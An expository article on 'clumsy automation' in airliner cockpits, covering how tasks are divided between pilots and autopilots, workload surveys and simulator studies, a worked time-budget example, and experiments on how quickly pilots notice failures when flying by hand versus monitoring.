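# Clumsy automation in the cockpit and the division of tasks between pilots and automation

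## How cockpit work is divided between pilots and automation

Clumsy automation reduces a person's workload when it is already low and adds to it when it is already high. Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, coined the term in the late 1980s while studying airline pilots and their new computers. The term relates to an older design question, which is how to divide tasks between a machine and the person operating it, and who is responsible for each task. Engineers call this decision task allocation, or function allocation. In an airliner, it starts from the crew's work.

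### The crew's tasks and the machines that share them

Billings (1991), in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, divided flying into five functions that pilots or automation must perform: keeping the aircraft's attitude steady, steering its path in three dimensions, managing its position along the route, running its systems (fuel, hydraulics, electricity, cabin pressure) and talking to air traffic control. Pilots learn a shorter version, "aviate, navigate, communicate." The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 25* (2011), which sets out how the regulator decides the smallest crew an airliner may carry, has a similar list but adds collision avoidance and command decisions. Each task is simple enough alone, but Billings noted that the workload becomes severe when several must be done at the same time under demanding conditions.

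The autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system do much of the work in the cockpit. The autopilot moves the control surfaces. The earliest autopilots only kept the wings level, and the one that Wiley Post took around the world in 1933 held pitch, roll and yaw. Later models could hold a heading or an altitude, and eventually follow radio beams. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, usually to hold a speed. Pilots enter the route and performance data into the flight management system, a computer that then guides the autopilot and engines.

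Pilots can instruct this equipment in two ways, which Sarter and Woods (1993) describe in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. They can type a sequence of positions, altitudes and speeds into the control display unit, which has a keyboard and screen, and then switch on lateral and vertical navigation. The computer follows these targets in turn without further input. Or they can turn knobs on the mode control panel to set a single heading, altitude or speed. Typing suits the cruise, when plans rarely change, while the knobs suit sudden instructions from a controller. In both cases the pilot also selects a mode, which determines which targets the automation follows and how it responds to the pilot's inputs. Text labels on the instruments show which modes are active.

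### Control loops, and who closes them

A control loop is the cycle of reading a value such as pitch, comparing it with a target and correcting it. Control loops are nested. To reach the next point on the route (the outer loop), the aircraft must hold a certain heading and altitude (the intermediate loop), and to hold those it needs constant small corrections in pitch and roll (the inner loop). The loops differ mainly in how often they need attention, which engineers call bandwidth.

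*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes the control of a flight as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop is the yaw damper, which suppresses a side-to-side oscillation generally too fast for a human to correct. The next is moment-to-moment steering, by hand or by autopilot, followed by navigation. Final approach is an awkward case of navigation because it combines fairly fast corrections with very little room for error. The outermost loop contains decisions that come up once in a flight or not at all, such as which airport to divert to. Wiener and Curry expected pilots to keep those decisions, for reasons that included software cost, legal liability and social pressure. They also noted that the flight director is an exception to this nesting, because it computes and displays steering commands that the pilot follows by hand.

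When the autopilot closes a control loop, the pilot's job changes from controlling to monitoring. Controlling means seeing an error and correcting it, while monitoring means comparing what the autopilot is doing with what it should be doing and acting only if the two differ. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) uses a coffee maker to illustrate the difference between being out of the loop and on it. Someone who sets the timer and goes to bed is out of the loop, while someone who has to stay up all night supervising the coffee maker, ready to step in, is on the loop.

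Automation can also monitor a flight, as a ground proximity warning system does when it tracks the height of an aircraft that a pilot may be flying by hand. Wiener and Curry therefore treated the automation of control and the automation of monitoring as two independent scales. They expected high workload and fatigue when both are manual, and boredom, complacency and declining skill when both are automatic. Complacency here means checking an automatic system less often than its actual reliability warrants.

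The two pilots also split controlling and monitoring between themselves. One is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring, and either the captain or the first officer may take either role. Airlines used to call the second one the "pilot not flying." The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, dropped that name. Its *AC 120-71A* (2003) says the term "misses the point" because accident data and studies of crews had shown how much depends on that pilot as a monitor. A later FAA safety alert, which 50skyshades summarized in *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles*, makes the pilot flying responsible for managing the flight path and the pilot monitoring responsible for watching where the aircraft is and where it is heading. If the pilot flying has to do something distracting, the two should swap roles. The pilot flying may not be touching the control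 column. When the autopilot is engaged, that pilot manages the automation that flies the aircraft, so both pilots are to some degree monitors.

### One approach to landing

*Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) reprints a pilot's account of an approach to Atlanta that illustrates this division of work. The aircraft was level at 5,000 feet with the autopilot on. The crew had armed the autopilot for an instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams that lead to the runway. The localizer beam gives left-right guidance, and the glide slope beam gives the angle of descent. An armed autopilot keeps doing what it is doing until it picks up a beam, then follows that beam.

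About fifteen nautical miles out, the autopilot captured the localizer. The reporting pilot confirmed that the signal came from the right transmitter. The captain, following company procedure, turned a knob to set the heading they would need if they abandoned the landing. The autopilot was handling the inner and intermediate control loops, while the pilots were verifying, preparing for a contingency and watching.

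Normally the autopilot would then have intercepted the glide slope and started down while the autothrottle held the speed. The crew would have lowered the flaps and landing gear, run the checklist, answered the controller and called out any deviation in speed or descent rate. But the captain's knob was also a push button, and that day the captain had pressed it without knowing. The autopilot stopped following the localizer and held its heading instead. Neither pilot saw the label change, and the aircraft began to drift right. The drift was too small to see on the scale the crew had chosen for their map display.

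The reporting pilot noticed that the aircraft had passed the glide slope without descending, read the label, told the captain, disconnected the autopilot and steered back by hand. At that moment the controller called to warn that they were drifting into the parallel approach. They recovered without further trouble. The pilot had to switch quickly from monitoring to controlling, and to work out what the autopilot was doing before taking over from it.

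### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a pilot's limited time and attention. Researchers measure it in three main ways. The first is to ask pilots for ratings. The best-known questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, has six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Nelson, in *Automation, workload and safety*, recalls a workload scale for test pilots that was adapted from the Cooper-Harper ratings, which they use to grade how an aircraft handles. The second method gives the pilot a side task, such as responding to a light, and treats slower or missed responses as a sign that the main task leaves little spare capacity. The third compares the time that tasks need with the time available. For example, a pilot with 45 seconds of work to do in the next minute is 75 percent occupied.

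The three need not agree, and automation makes it harder to choose between them. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, observed that the new cockpits required less physical work and more planning, choosing and monitoring. Counting a pilot's hand movements would miss most of that mental work. The FAA's guidance on minimum crew, *AC 25.1523-1* (1993), says that evaluating workload is "far less straightforward" than checking whether a pilot can reach the controls, and that it is usually the main factor in the crew decision.

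### Fixed and adaptive allocation, and the Fitts list

Under fixed allocation, the designer decides in advance which tasks the pilot does and which the automation does. The yaw damper is close to a pure example. Under adaptive allocation, the division changes during the flight, for instance when the pilot's workload rises. The ordinary autopilot falls between the two, since the pilot decides when to switch it on. Wiener and Curry thought the operator would have to keep making that decision in most complex systems, because a computer has great difficulty detecting when the demands on an operator are too high. They wanted crews trained to treat automation as a helper they could call on. But calling on it adds a task when the crew is busiest.

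The classic method of fixed allocation dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. Two short lists in the report compared humans with the machines of the day. Humans were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculating) and doing many things at once. Later designers used the Fitts list as a rule for breaking a job into tasks and giving each one to whichever side does it better. For example, the machine handles yaw damping, while the captain chooses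 a diversion airport.

The human half of the Fitts list was still in use forty years later, when Billings defended the pilot's place in the cockpit on the grounds that people pick out signals in noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw. Wiener and Curry were more critical of such comparisons, calling them "time-honored cliches." They preferred to ask under what conditions a human should be part of the control loop, and what the drawbacks of including or excluding one would be. The Fitts list also compares abilities one task at a time and does not cover when the tasks must be done.

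### From three pilots to two

By 1980, microprocessors had made it practical to automate most of what a crew did, and Wiener and Curry wrote that the question was now whether a function should be automated, rather than whether it could be. Airlines had strong reasons to automate. Jet fuel rose from about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 to 70 cents at the end of 1979, and one analysis of a major US carrier found that saving 3 percent of its fuel could raise profits by 23 percent. Computers could fly climbs and descents more economically than pilots did by hand. Safety was another reason, because crew error was a factor in so many accidents and the ground proximity warning system had already reduced the number of aircraft flown into terrain.

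The new airliners of the early 1980s, the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, had what pilots came to call glass cockpits. *Communications and Decision Making In The Glass Cockpit* (Lee, 1989) defines these as flight decks with mainly cathode ray tube displays in place of electromechanical instruments. Better radios had long since replaced the radio operator, and automatic navigation systems had replaced the navigator. The new airliners also did without the flight engineer, who ran the engines and aircraft systems from a separate panel, which reduced the crew from the three of earlier large jets to two.

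Eliminating the flight engineer was a labor dispute as well as an engineering one. Jean-Pierre Daniel, who had worked on the A310's cockpit, recalled that airlines had pressed the designers to automate until the unions had no plausible argument for keeping a flight engineer (Learmount, *Flight International*, 1996). Boeing designed a three-person 767 cockpit alongside the two-person one in case unions or regulators insisted on it. In 1981 a US presidential task force examined the question and decided in favor of the new two-person aircraft. Comparing two generations of the DC-9, it found that automation had changed the number of the pilot's tasks but not their nature. Billings disagreed, arguing that a pilot who has to program and monitor the system that steers the aircraft, rather than steer it, is doing different work.

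Automation took over some of the flight engineer's work, and the two remaining pilots took on the rest. In another report that Wiener reprinted, one pilot complained that colleagues fresh from three-person cockpits were not used to how much the non-flying pilot has to do in a crew of two. The pilot said that a first officer who was flying often ended up doing both jobs, and that bad weather or an airport like LaGuardia made this worse. *Workload and Automation* (1989), a paper on Airbus's design approach, presents automation as the way to let two people fly every kind of route, including the longest, but also states that "little is known about the true relationship between workload and automation."

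### The term "clumsy automation"

Wiener spent three years in the 1980s with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots liked the aircraft, but Wiener (1989) reported in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* that they had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload. Sarter and Woods credit the term "clumsy automation" to this report and a 1988 publication by Wiener. They define it as technology that creates or worsens bottlenecks in busy, critical periods and tends to help in routine ones. Woods also applied the idea outside aviation, to control rooms and surgical operating rooms, where work also comes in bursts.

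Concern about clumsy automation predates the term. One of Wiener and Curry's guidelines in 1980 was to design automation so that peaks of task demand do not become excessive. They reasoned that monitoring generally comes second to tasks that events force on the crew. When a peak fills all of a pilot's time, the pilot stops monitoring, which is much of the job in an automated cockpit. A low average workload does not rule out such peaks. Daniel said in 1994 that pilots' workload was "certainly not too much" and might even need to go up. That could be true of the flight as a whole even if crews were overloaded for ten minutes of it.

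Unreliability is the first of two faults that are easy to confuse with clumsiness. In 1979 a Nord 262 was climbing out of Los Angeles when a device meant to respond to engine failure feathered the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air. The engine was healthy, but a hydraulic hose in the device's sensing mechanism had broken. The crew then shut down the left engine by mistake, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, killing people on board. The device was faulty regardless of the crew's workload, whereas clumsy automation can work exactly as its designers intended.

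Automation can also be hard to use. When Sarter and Woods surveyed Boeing 737-300 pilots, 54 reports concerned entries that the flight management computer had rejected. Three software versions were in service, each requiring a different format for the same altitude restriction, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right one. This is a nuisance at the gate, but it becomes clumsiness when pilots have to type during a descent, as they often did. Six other reports described trouble leaving the autopilot's approach mode. In one, a controller suddenly told a crew on final descent to stay level and turn 90 degrees left. The crew tried two other modes, but neither engaged, so they switched off all the automation while close to the ground and short of time.

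The evidence available to Billings indicated that automation reduced pilots' workload in cruise but increased it during climb and descent. He thought this evidence could not show whether designers had automated the wrong tasks or had automated the right ones but given pilots controls that were too complicated to use quickly. The first problem would require a different division of tasks, while the second would require only a better interface.

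## How automation moves work from quiet to busy phases of flight

Automation can make the cruise easier and the descent harder because using it is itself work. Before the flight management system can guide the aircraft along a new path, a pilot has to decide on the path, find the right page on the control display unit, type the entries, compare them with the chart and select the right mode. The pilot then confirms that the mode is active and keeps checking the aircraft's progress. Flying by hand, or with the knobs on the mode control panel, skips most of these steps but requires regular attention throughout. Automation therefore replaces steady work with a burst of work at the start and lighter checking afterwards.

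Programming the automation is more worthwhile the longer the instructions stay valid. In cruise, one set of entries can guide the aircraft for hours, and crews can do much of the typing at the gate, when they are not also flying. Wiener and Curry observed that designers and pilots are "only too happy" to give the autopilot control in cruise, the least critical part of the flight. Near an airport, an instruction may last only a minute or two, because controllers space aircraft for landing by changing their headings, speeds, altitudes and sometimes runways. Each change can make earlier entries useless and require new ones just as the crew is lowering the flaps, running checklists and answering the radio.

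The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998) indicates which changes cause trouble. The Bureau, then Australia's accident investigator, asked Asia-Pacific airline pilots to describe an occasion when they had difficulty following a controller's instruction in a glass-cockpit aircraft. Runway changes were the most common answer, at 27 percent, followed by speed changes at 24 percent and changes to the standard arrival route, the published path into an airport, at 17 percent. Changes to departure routes accounted for only 3 percent. Some of these difficulties had causes other than typing. Modern jets do not easily slow down and descend at the same time, and one pilot complained that the aircraft could not meet late speed restrictions that the computer could handle.

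Other answers describe the burden of programming. One pilot wrote that when the arrival route into Sydney changes late, both pilots are needed to enter the new one and check it against the chart, and that its restrictions already apply before the crew knows what they are. Another, given an unexpected arrival into Tokyo, wrote that in an older aircraft the crew would simply have flown toward the next radio beacon.

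Some Sydney controllers had noticed that glass-cockpit aircraft were slow to leave holding patterns because the crew had to make several keystrokes before the aircraft could turn toward its next waypoint. So they first gave the crew a heading, which a pilot can set quickly with a knob, and only later cleared the aircraft direct to the waypoint. The aircraft turned on time, and the crew could enter the waypoint afterward.

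### A runway change three minutes before landing

One respondent recalled a change between Sydney's parallel runways with eight nautical miles to go, which kept the supporting pilot's head down over the computer. Another, new to the aircraft, had to change runways at San Francisco in poor visibility. Changing the landing beam's frequency and the programmed route took a long time, and the pilot remembered this being faster and easier on the older Boeing 747-300. In several cases the crew could not reprogram the computer before landing, and either abandoned the approach or flew it by hand.

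A time budget with made-up numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose the controller assigns the parallel runway when an aircraft is eight nautical miles from the runway at 160 knots, which leaves 180 seconds until landing. The busier pilot already has 100 seconds of ordinary approach work. Tuning the new beam, reading the new chart and going over the plan with the other pilot adds 40 seconds. Reprogramming the computer adds 50 seconds, 30 for typing and 20 for checking. If the crew uses the mode control panel instead, working out and setting the turns and descent takes 25 seconds.

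If the controller announces the runway half an hour earlier, while the aircraft is still in cruise, the crew can tune the radios, read the charts, discuss the approach and type it into the flight management computer before the descent begins.

| When the crew learns of the change | How it follows the new path | Ordinary work | Tuning, chart and plan | Typing and checking | Extra steering | Total in the last 180 seconds | Share of time occupied |
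|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes before landing | Reprograms the computer | 100 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 190 | 106% |
| Three minutes before landing | Uses the mode control panel | 100 | 40 | 0 | 25 | 165 | 92% |
| Half an hour before landing | Reprograms the computer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 56% |
| Half an hour before landing | Uses the mode control panel | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 125 | 69% |

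With early notice, the pilot can do the 50 seconds of typing and checking during the cruise, so the flight management system saves 25 seconds of work in the busiest three minutes. With late notice, the pilot uses the same equipment and makes the same number of keystrokes but has to do so on the approach, where this takes 25 seconds longer than using the knobs and pushes the total work past the time available.

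Automation reduces the crew's workload in a given period only if it saves them more time than they spend setting it up and checking it during that period. In the example, automation saves 25 seconds, while setup and checking during that period take 50 seconds with late notice and no time with early notice.

Measuring workload over a whole flight can hide the work that automation adds during busy phases. If the computer saved the crew 20 minutes of steering during the cruise but added 25 seconds of work during a late runway change, the crew would still save 19 minutes and 35 seconds overall. A pilot could truthfully report that automation reduces total workload but makes the busiest three minutes harder.

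Repeated changes make reprogramming even less worthwhile, because the crew has to do the typing whether or not the new instructions last. A pilot arriving in London in a 747-400 reported four runway changes, the last of them after the autopilot had captured both landing beams. The pilot conceded that this would probably have been difficult in an older aircraft too. If there is an even chance that the controller will change the runway again before the entries become useful, the expected time saved in the example falls to 12.5 seconds, while reprogramming still takes 50.

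A budget in seconds omits both a benefit of reprogramming and some effects of overload. Reprogramming gives the crew an accurate map of the new approach, which they lose if they rely on the knobs. But an overloaded pilot may neglect other tasks as well as finish ten seconds late. Wiener and Curry noted that pilots tend to handle unusual tasks one at a time, and that it was not uncommon to see them concentrate on a difficult turn onto course and neglect their airspeed. A hurried pilot may also select the wrong mode.

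### What pilots reported

Wiener's field study of Boeing 757 crews is the best-known source for this pattern. He mailed volunteers questionnaires in 1986 and 1987 with the same 36 attitude questions. The pilots averaged about 500 hours on the 757 in the first round and 1,100 in the second. Wiener reported that pilots had mixed feelings about workload and that crews had less time to look outside near airports. He also found that air traffic control limited their use of the 757's features, especially vertical navigation, which manages the climb and descent. These findings fit the mechanism, but they rest on pilots' opinions of their work, and Wiener did not time the tasks.

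For the Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999), Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses followed Continental Airlines pilots who were moving to the 757, most of them to their first glass cockpit. They analyzed questionnaires from 147 pilots at the start of training, 99 of whom were still taking part about a year after they began flying the aircraft. The pilots started with more positive attitudes and less apprehension than Wiener had seen in his earlier studies, but they were still concerned about having enough time to look outside.

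The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation surveyed a much larger sample. It distributed 5,023 forms through airlines' safety departments and got 1,268 back, a response rate of about 25 percent, so pilots with strong views may be overrepresented. About half agreed that automation did not cope well with last-minute changes from controllers, and 37 percent agreed that there was too much programming below 10,000 feet. There was also evidence that pilots sometimes had too little work, since 36 percent found the quiet periods in an automated aircraft boring and 32 percent had at some time fallen asleep on the flight deck without meaning to.

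The strongest contrary evidence comes from the same survey. Most respondents thought automation had reduced their total workload, and 77 percent agreed that it reduced their workload in an emergency. The Bureau noted that this contradicted anecdotes about automation making busy periods busier. If automation always added work at busy times, pilots should have complained most about emergencies.

The balance between the work the autopilot saves and the work of setting it up may explain the difference. In many emergencies the autopilot can keep holding its current heading and altitude, which saves the crew a great deal of steering and requires little setting up. A runway change gives the autopilot a new task, so the crew has to set it up before it saves them any work. The survey did not test this explanation, but the explanation suggests that clumsiness depends more on how often the crew has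 to give new instructions than on how busy the crew is.

Pilots were divided in their written answers. Of the 758 who explained how automation had affected their workload, 447 said they had less work than in aircraft without a flight management system. Another 148 said that some parts of their workload had increased and others had decreased, or that their priorities had changed. In this mixed group, 105 pilots named a phase of flight or type of event, and 45 percent of these said their workload had risen in emergencies, late changes and diversions. Of the 447 who reported less work overall, only 75 were that specific. Seventeen percent of those 75 reported more work in such situations and 16 percent reported less, though for this group the Bureau also counted holding and navigation.

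These percentages come to roughly 60 pilots who described extra work in demanding situations in answer to an open-ended question. Others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it, but the answers do not support the idea that all pilots of automated aircraft find their busy periods harder.

Even when pilots did report a change in workload, automation was not necessarily the direct cause. One pilot wrote that automation was very beneficial in normal operations, but that workload was extremely high in abnormal ones because the crew now had only two members. Of the 40 pilots in the mixed group who gave a reason for the change, a quarter mentioned the smaller crew. An airline that replaces a three-person aircraft with an automated two-person one changes both the level of automation and the crew size, and it is hard to separate their effects by surveying the remaining pilots.

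The evidence is mixed on whether the problem fades as pilots gain experience, as it should if it were mainly a matter of learning to use the computer. About ten years after Wiener's study, the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation repeated ten of his questions, some of them reworded. Its respondents averaged 2,264 hours on their aircraft, about twice as many as Wiener's pilots in his second round, yet their answers did not differ significantly from those of his pilots. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another large US airline. They also found attitudes remarkably stable compared with Wiener's results a decade before, although pilots felt more comfortable with automation as they gained experience. Greater comfort doesn't necessarily mean that late reprogramming takes less time.

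The comparison over time is weakest on workload. Wiener asked pilots whether they agreed that automation "does not reduce total workload, since there is more to monitor now." The Bureau's version left out the clause about monitoring. A pilot who thought automation had not reduced workload, but blamed programming rather than monitoring, might have answered the two versions differently.

### The DC-9 and the MD-88

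Surveys ask pilots to compare aircraft from memory, often years after they last flew the older one. A simulator allows a more direct comparison. *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* (Kanki, Gregorich, Wiener, Curry and colleagues, 1991) reports a study in which volunteer airline pilots flew a simulated mission in either a DC-9-30, which had a traditional cockpit, or its derivative, the MD-88, which had a glass cockpit.

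The differences in performance were generally small, but any differences favored the DC-9 crews. The MD-88 crews rated their own workload higher than the DC-9 crews did. The severity of errors did not differ significantly between the two groups, and their answers to questionnaires about attitudes were similar.

These ratings are better evidence on workload than the surveys, because the pilots gave them just after the flight. Crew size does not confound the comparison either, since both aircraft carry two pilots. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that modern cockpits generally make flying easier. But different crews flew the two aircraft, so training or experience could explain some of the gap. The higher rating in the MD-88 also does not by itself establish that reprogramming caused the extra work, or that the extra work came at the busiest moments.

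The result may be consistent with the Bureau's survey, in which most pilots thought automation had reduced their workload. Pilots answering from memory may have averaged over many hours of quiet cruise, while a rating of a single simulated flight reflects only that flight.

There was also disagreement about what workload ratings could show. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (1991), Harry Orlady, a retired United Airlines captain, discussed two rounds of interviews with pilots of advanced aircraft who had submitted incident reports. The second round covered 92 pilots from 13 US airlines, about a third of them from a single company. Orlady thought researchers were "still a long way from having a neat method" for measuring pilot workload. A task that is very hard for a poorly trained pilot can be simple for a well-trained one, so a high rating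 may reflect the training program as much as the cockpit.

Orlady also objected to treating the workload in older aircraft as the norm. He wrote that people had almost come to call any increase in workload bad and any decrease good, regardless of its timing, duration or consequences. This objection applies to the MD-88 result, since a slightly higher rating is not necessarily an unacceptable one. But it also supports the concern about clumsy automation, which is about when the work occurs. An extra minute of typing may do some good in cruise if it keeps a bored crew alert, but on final approach it may leave nobody watching the flight path.

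Some researchers took the problem seriously without concluding that cockpits should have less automation. In *Flight Deck Automation and Pilot Workload*, Kantowitz (1992) cited Wiener and colleagues for the view that pilots regard automation as a mixed blessing. He then discussed how glass cockpits might cause workload problems, so that designers could avoid them. He wanted designers to take more account of pilots' limitations and expectations, not to avoid high levels of automation.

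### How people adapt to clumsy systems

People who have to work with a clumsy system adapt by changing when and how they use it. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* (Cook, Woods and colleagues, 1991), which describes the introduction of a new computer system in a group of operating rooms used for heart surgery. The staff adjusted both the system and their own tasks so that they could keep up with the demands of the operation.

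In *Adapting to New Technology in the Operating Room* (1996), Cook and Woods traced how physicians used a new patient-monitoring system in cardiac anesthesia during 22 procedures, most of which used a heart-lung bypass. The system created extra physical and mental work, which tended to fall at times of high demand. Because the operating room is very different from a cockpit, this finding makes it less likely that clumsiness is limited to flight management systems or air traffic control.

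In a chapter on how practitioners adapt to clumsy technology, Woods, Dekker and colleagues distinguish system tailoring from task tailoring. In system tailoring, people change the device or its surroundings so that they can keep working as before. In task tailoring, they change how they work to fit the device.

Respondents to a Bureau of Air Safety Investigation survey confirmed that pilots commonly typed false information into the flight management system to make it behave as they wanted. Most cases occurred during descent and approach, when the pilot wanted a different descent path from the one the computer had calculated. This is system tailoring, because the pilot adapts the device to an existing plan. The Bureau had no evidence that the practice reduced safety but thought it encouraged bad habits. It was more concerned about pilots who entered false data to override warnings such as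 "INSUFFICIENT FUEL."

Task tailoring can be as simple as asking the controller for help. One respondent, when cleared to an unfamiliar waypoint, would sometimes ask for an initial heading and then look for the waypoint while the aircraft was turning. The typing takes just as long, but the pilot no longer has to finish it before starting the turn. A more drastic form of task tailoring is to switch off the automation and fly by hand.

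These adaptations can make a clumsy system look better than it is. If crews have learned to type early, ask for headings or avoid a troublesome function, an observer will see less overload than if the crews used the system as its designers intended. The problems may instead show up as false entries in the computer or expensive functions that nobody uses. Cook, Woods and colleagues thought that studying such tailoring could help designers by exposing previously hidden patterns of work.

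### When an autopilot is not worth switching on

Kirlik (1991) showed in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* that leaving an aid off can be the best available choice, though it can look like stubbornness or poor training. His evidence came from a laboratory simulation in which people flew a scout helicopter over a partly forested area of 100 square miles. In 30-minute missions, they earned points by finding cargo, bringing it home and engaging enemy craft. They also had to direct four friendly helicopters by typing commands in a text editor.

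The scout helicopter had an autopilot that could steer around trees to a chosen point on the map. The experimenters expected people working alone to fly by hand most of the time, switch on the autopilot before typing and take back control afterwards. This would have used the strengths of both, because a skilled person could fly faster and use less fuel than the autopilot, while the autopilot could keep the helicopter moving when the person was busy.

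None of the five people who worked alone did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one flew by hand almost all the time. The other two alternated, but they were no more likely to use the autopilot when typing than at other times.

This may be because choosing a point on the map and engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Setting up the autopilot could therefore take anywhere from a third as long as the typing to twice as long. Some of the typed commands were also urgent, and delaying them made the person more likely to lose a friendly helicopter for the rest of the mission.

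Kirlik worked out the best strategy with a Markov decision process, a model in which a system moves at random between states, a decision-maker chooses an action in each state, and every second in a state earns or loses something. His model had four states, defined by whether the scout was under manual or automatic control and whether there was typing to do. Flying on autopilot earned one unit per second. Flying by hand earned M units per second, where M measured the person's skill relative to the autopilot. The scout earned nothing when the person turned from hand-flying to typing, because it then coasted to a stop. It also earned nothing while the person was setting up the autopilot. If the typing was urgent, each second of delay also incurred a penalty, P.

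He assumed that typing took 10 seconds on average, that 40 seconds passed between typing sessions, and that switching the autopilot off took one second. He then calculated the best strategy for different values of skill, set-up time and penalty. If the autopilot flew at least as well as the person, the person should always use it. If the person flew better, the best strategy depended on the set-up time and the penalty.

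Suppose a person flies 40 percent better than the autopilot and there is no penalty for delay. If the autopilot takes one second to set up, the strategy the experimenters expected is best and earns about 1.3 units per second. If setup takes more than seven seconds, the person does better by always flying by hand and letting the scout stop during typing, which earns about 1.1 units per second.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figures. Someone who always flies by hand earns 1.4 units per second for 40 of every 50 seconds, an average of 1.12. Someone who switches earns 66 units per cycle, 56 by hand and 10 on autopilot. With a one-second set-up, the cycle lasts 52 seconds and the average is 1.27. With an eight-second set-up, about what the real autopilot needed, the cycle lasts 59 seconds and the average falls to 1.12, no better than always flying by hand.

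Switching between the autopilot and manual control is even less worthwhile when the typing is urgent. When the penalty for each second of delay was five times the autopilot's gain per second, switching was best only if set-up took a second or less. For nearly all other values, the person should have used either the autopilot or manual control throughout, as three of the five people more or less did. Kirlik suggested that the other two also acted sensibly, since they seemed to take manual control when they needed to reach an exact spot that the map cursor was too coarse to specify.

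The study had only five participants, all young men from a university rather than professional pilots. Kirlik could not measure the penalty for delay, so he treated it as a rough indication of urgency. He did not claim that anyone had performed such a calculation. His model identifies what people would do if they had adapted well to the task, but does not describe how they adapted.

The helicopter was also unusually forgiving, because it stopped safely in midair when nobody was flying it. An airliner has to keep moving, so a pilot with typing to do would not just let go of the controls. The closer parallel is a crew that leaves the autopilot in a simple heading mode instead of reprogramming the flight management system, as in the second row of the runway example. Even so, Kirlik cited an aircraft simulation by Berg and Sheridan (1985) in which people were reluctant to use an autopilot because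 engaging it took more time and effort than it seemed worth.

In the 1993 article on this work, Kirlik concluded that the burden of managing automation can outweigh its benefits. A computer that switched itself on when workload rose could in principle remove part of that burden. Before building an aid, designers can use the model to calculate the longest set-up time at which switching it on is still worthwhile. They enter how often other tasks will interrupt the pilot, how long those tasks last and how urgent they are. In the helicopter task, with no urgent typing and a person who flew 40 percent better than the autopilot, that limit was about seven seconds.

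## Flying one control loop by hand or monitoring an autopilot

Kirlik's model of the helicopter task includes only time and points, so it leaves out the possibility that pilots notice sooner that something has gone wrong when they fly by hand. If they do, designers might want pilots to keep flying one axis, such as pitch (nose up or down), while the autopilot flies the other, even when the autopilot could fly both.

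Since the 1960s, researchers have introduced failures into simulated tasks and timed how long people take to notice them. They compare three participation modes: controlling both axes by hand, controlling one while the autopilot flies the other, and only monitoring. The results conflict. In simple laboratory tasks, people in control usually noticed a change sooner than people who were watching, but in airliner simulators, pilots noticed failures sooner when the autopilot was flying.

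### Why hand flying could help or hurt

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, gave reasons to expect either result. In their account, to notice a failure a person must compare current information with an expectation of how the system normally behaves. The information is noisy, because gusts also move an aircraft around, so people collect evidence until it convinces them. Waiting for more evidence helps only up to a point, because after enough time with a faulty system, a person starts to accept its behavior as normal.

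Hand control should give pilots a more precise expectation of how the aircraft will respond. Pilots who have just pulled the control column know how far they pulled it and can compare that with the aircraft's response. Someone watching an autopilot cannot easily tell whether a small movement is the autopilot's correction or a gust. A person in control can also test a suspicion by making an input and seeing what happens, as Kessel and Wickens noted in *The Internal Model*.

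A pilot flying by hand also gets information through proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. If ice makes an aircraft sluggish, the pilot has to push the column further than usual, and may feel this before any instrument shows an error.

But the same correction can hide the failure. A skilled pilot who compensates quickly keeps the needle centered, so the display looks normal and the only evidence is the change in the pilot's own movements. Wickens and Kessel cited research suggesting that people are less sensitive to the feel of their own movements (proprioception) than to what they see, particularly when the two conflict. An autopilot that does not compensate, by contrast, lets the error grow on the display, where a monitoring pilot can see it.

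Hand flying also takes attention. Suppose an instrument starts to give an obviously wrong reading. With made-up numbers, a monitoring pilot who checks it every 4 seconds will discover the fault after 2 seconds on average, while a pilot who is busy steering and checks it every 20 seconds will take 10. If the failure instead changes how the aircraft responds to the column, the pilot who is steering may notice almost at once, because they are already attending to that response.

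### Tracking a symbol on a screen

The simplest experiments use a tracking task. In the compensatory version, the screen shows only an error, such as the distance between a moving symbol and the center, and the person uses a stick to keep it close to zero. At some point the experimenter changes how the symbol responds to the stick. Lawrence Young of MIT published such an experiment in 1969, in which the people monitoring watched a display that someone else controlled. According to Wickens and Kessel, the monitors took two to five times as long as the controllers to notice the change.

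The advantage could come from moving a stick or from the stick having an effect. *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981) describes a version of the experiment that separates the two. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives the details. Active controllers tracked normally, and passive monitors only watched the active controllers' error. A third group, the inactive controllers, moved a stick that did nothing while their screen replayed an active controller's error, so they thought they were controlling it. Active controllers noticed the change in about one second. Inactive controllers took about 50 percent longer, and monitors took three to five times as long as active controllers.

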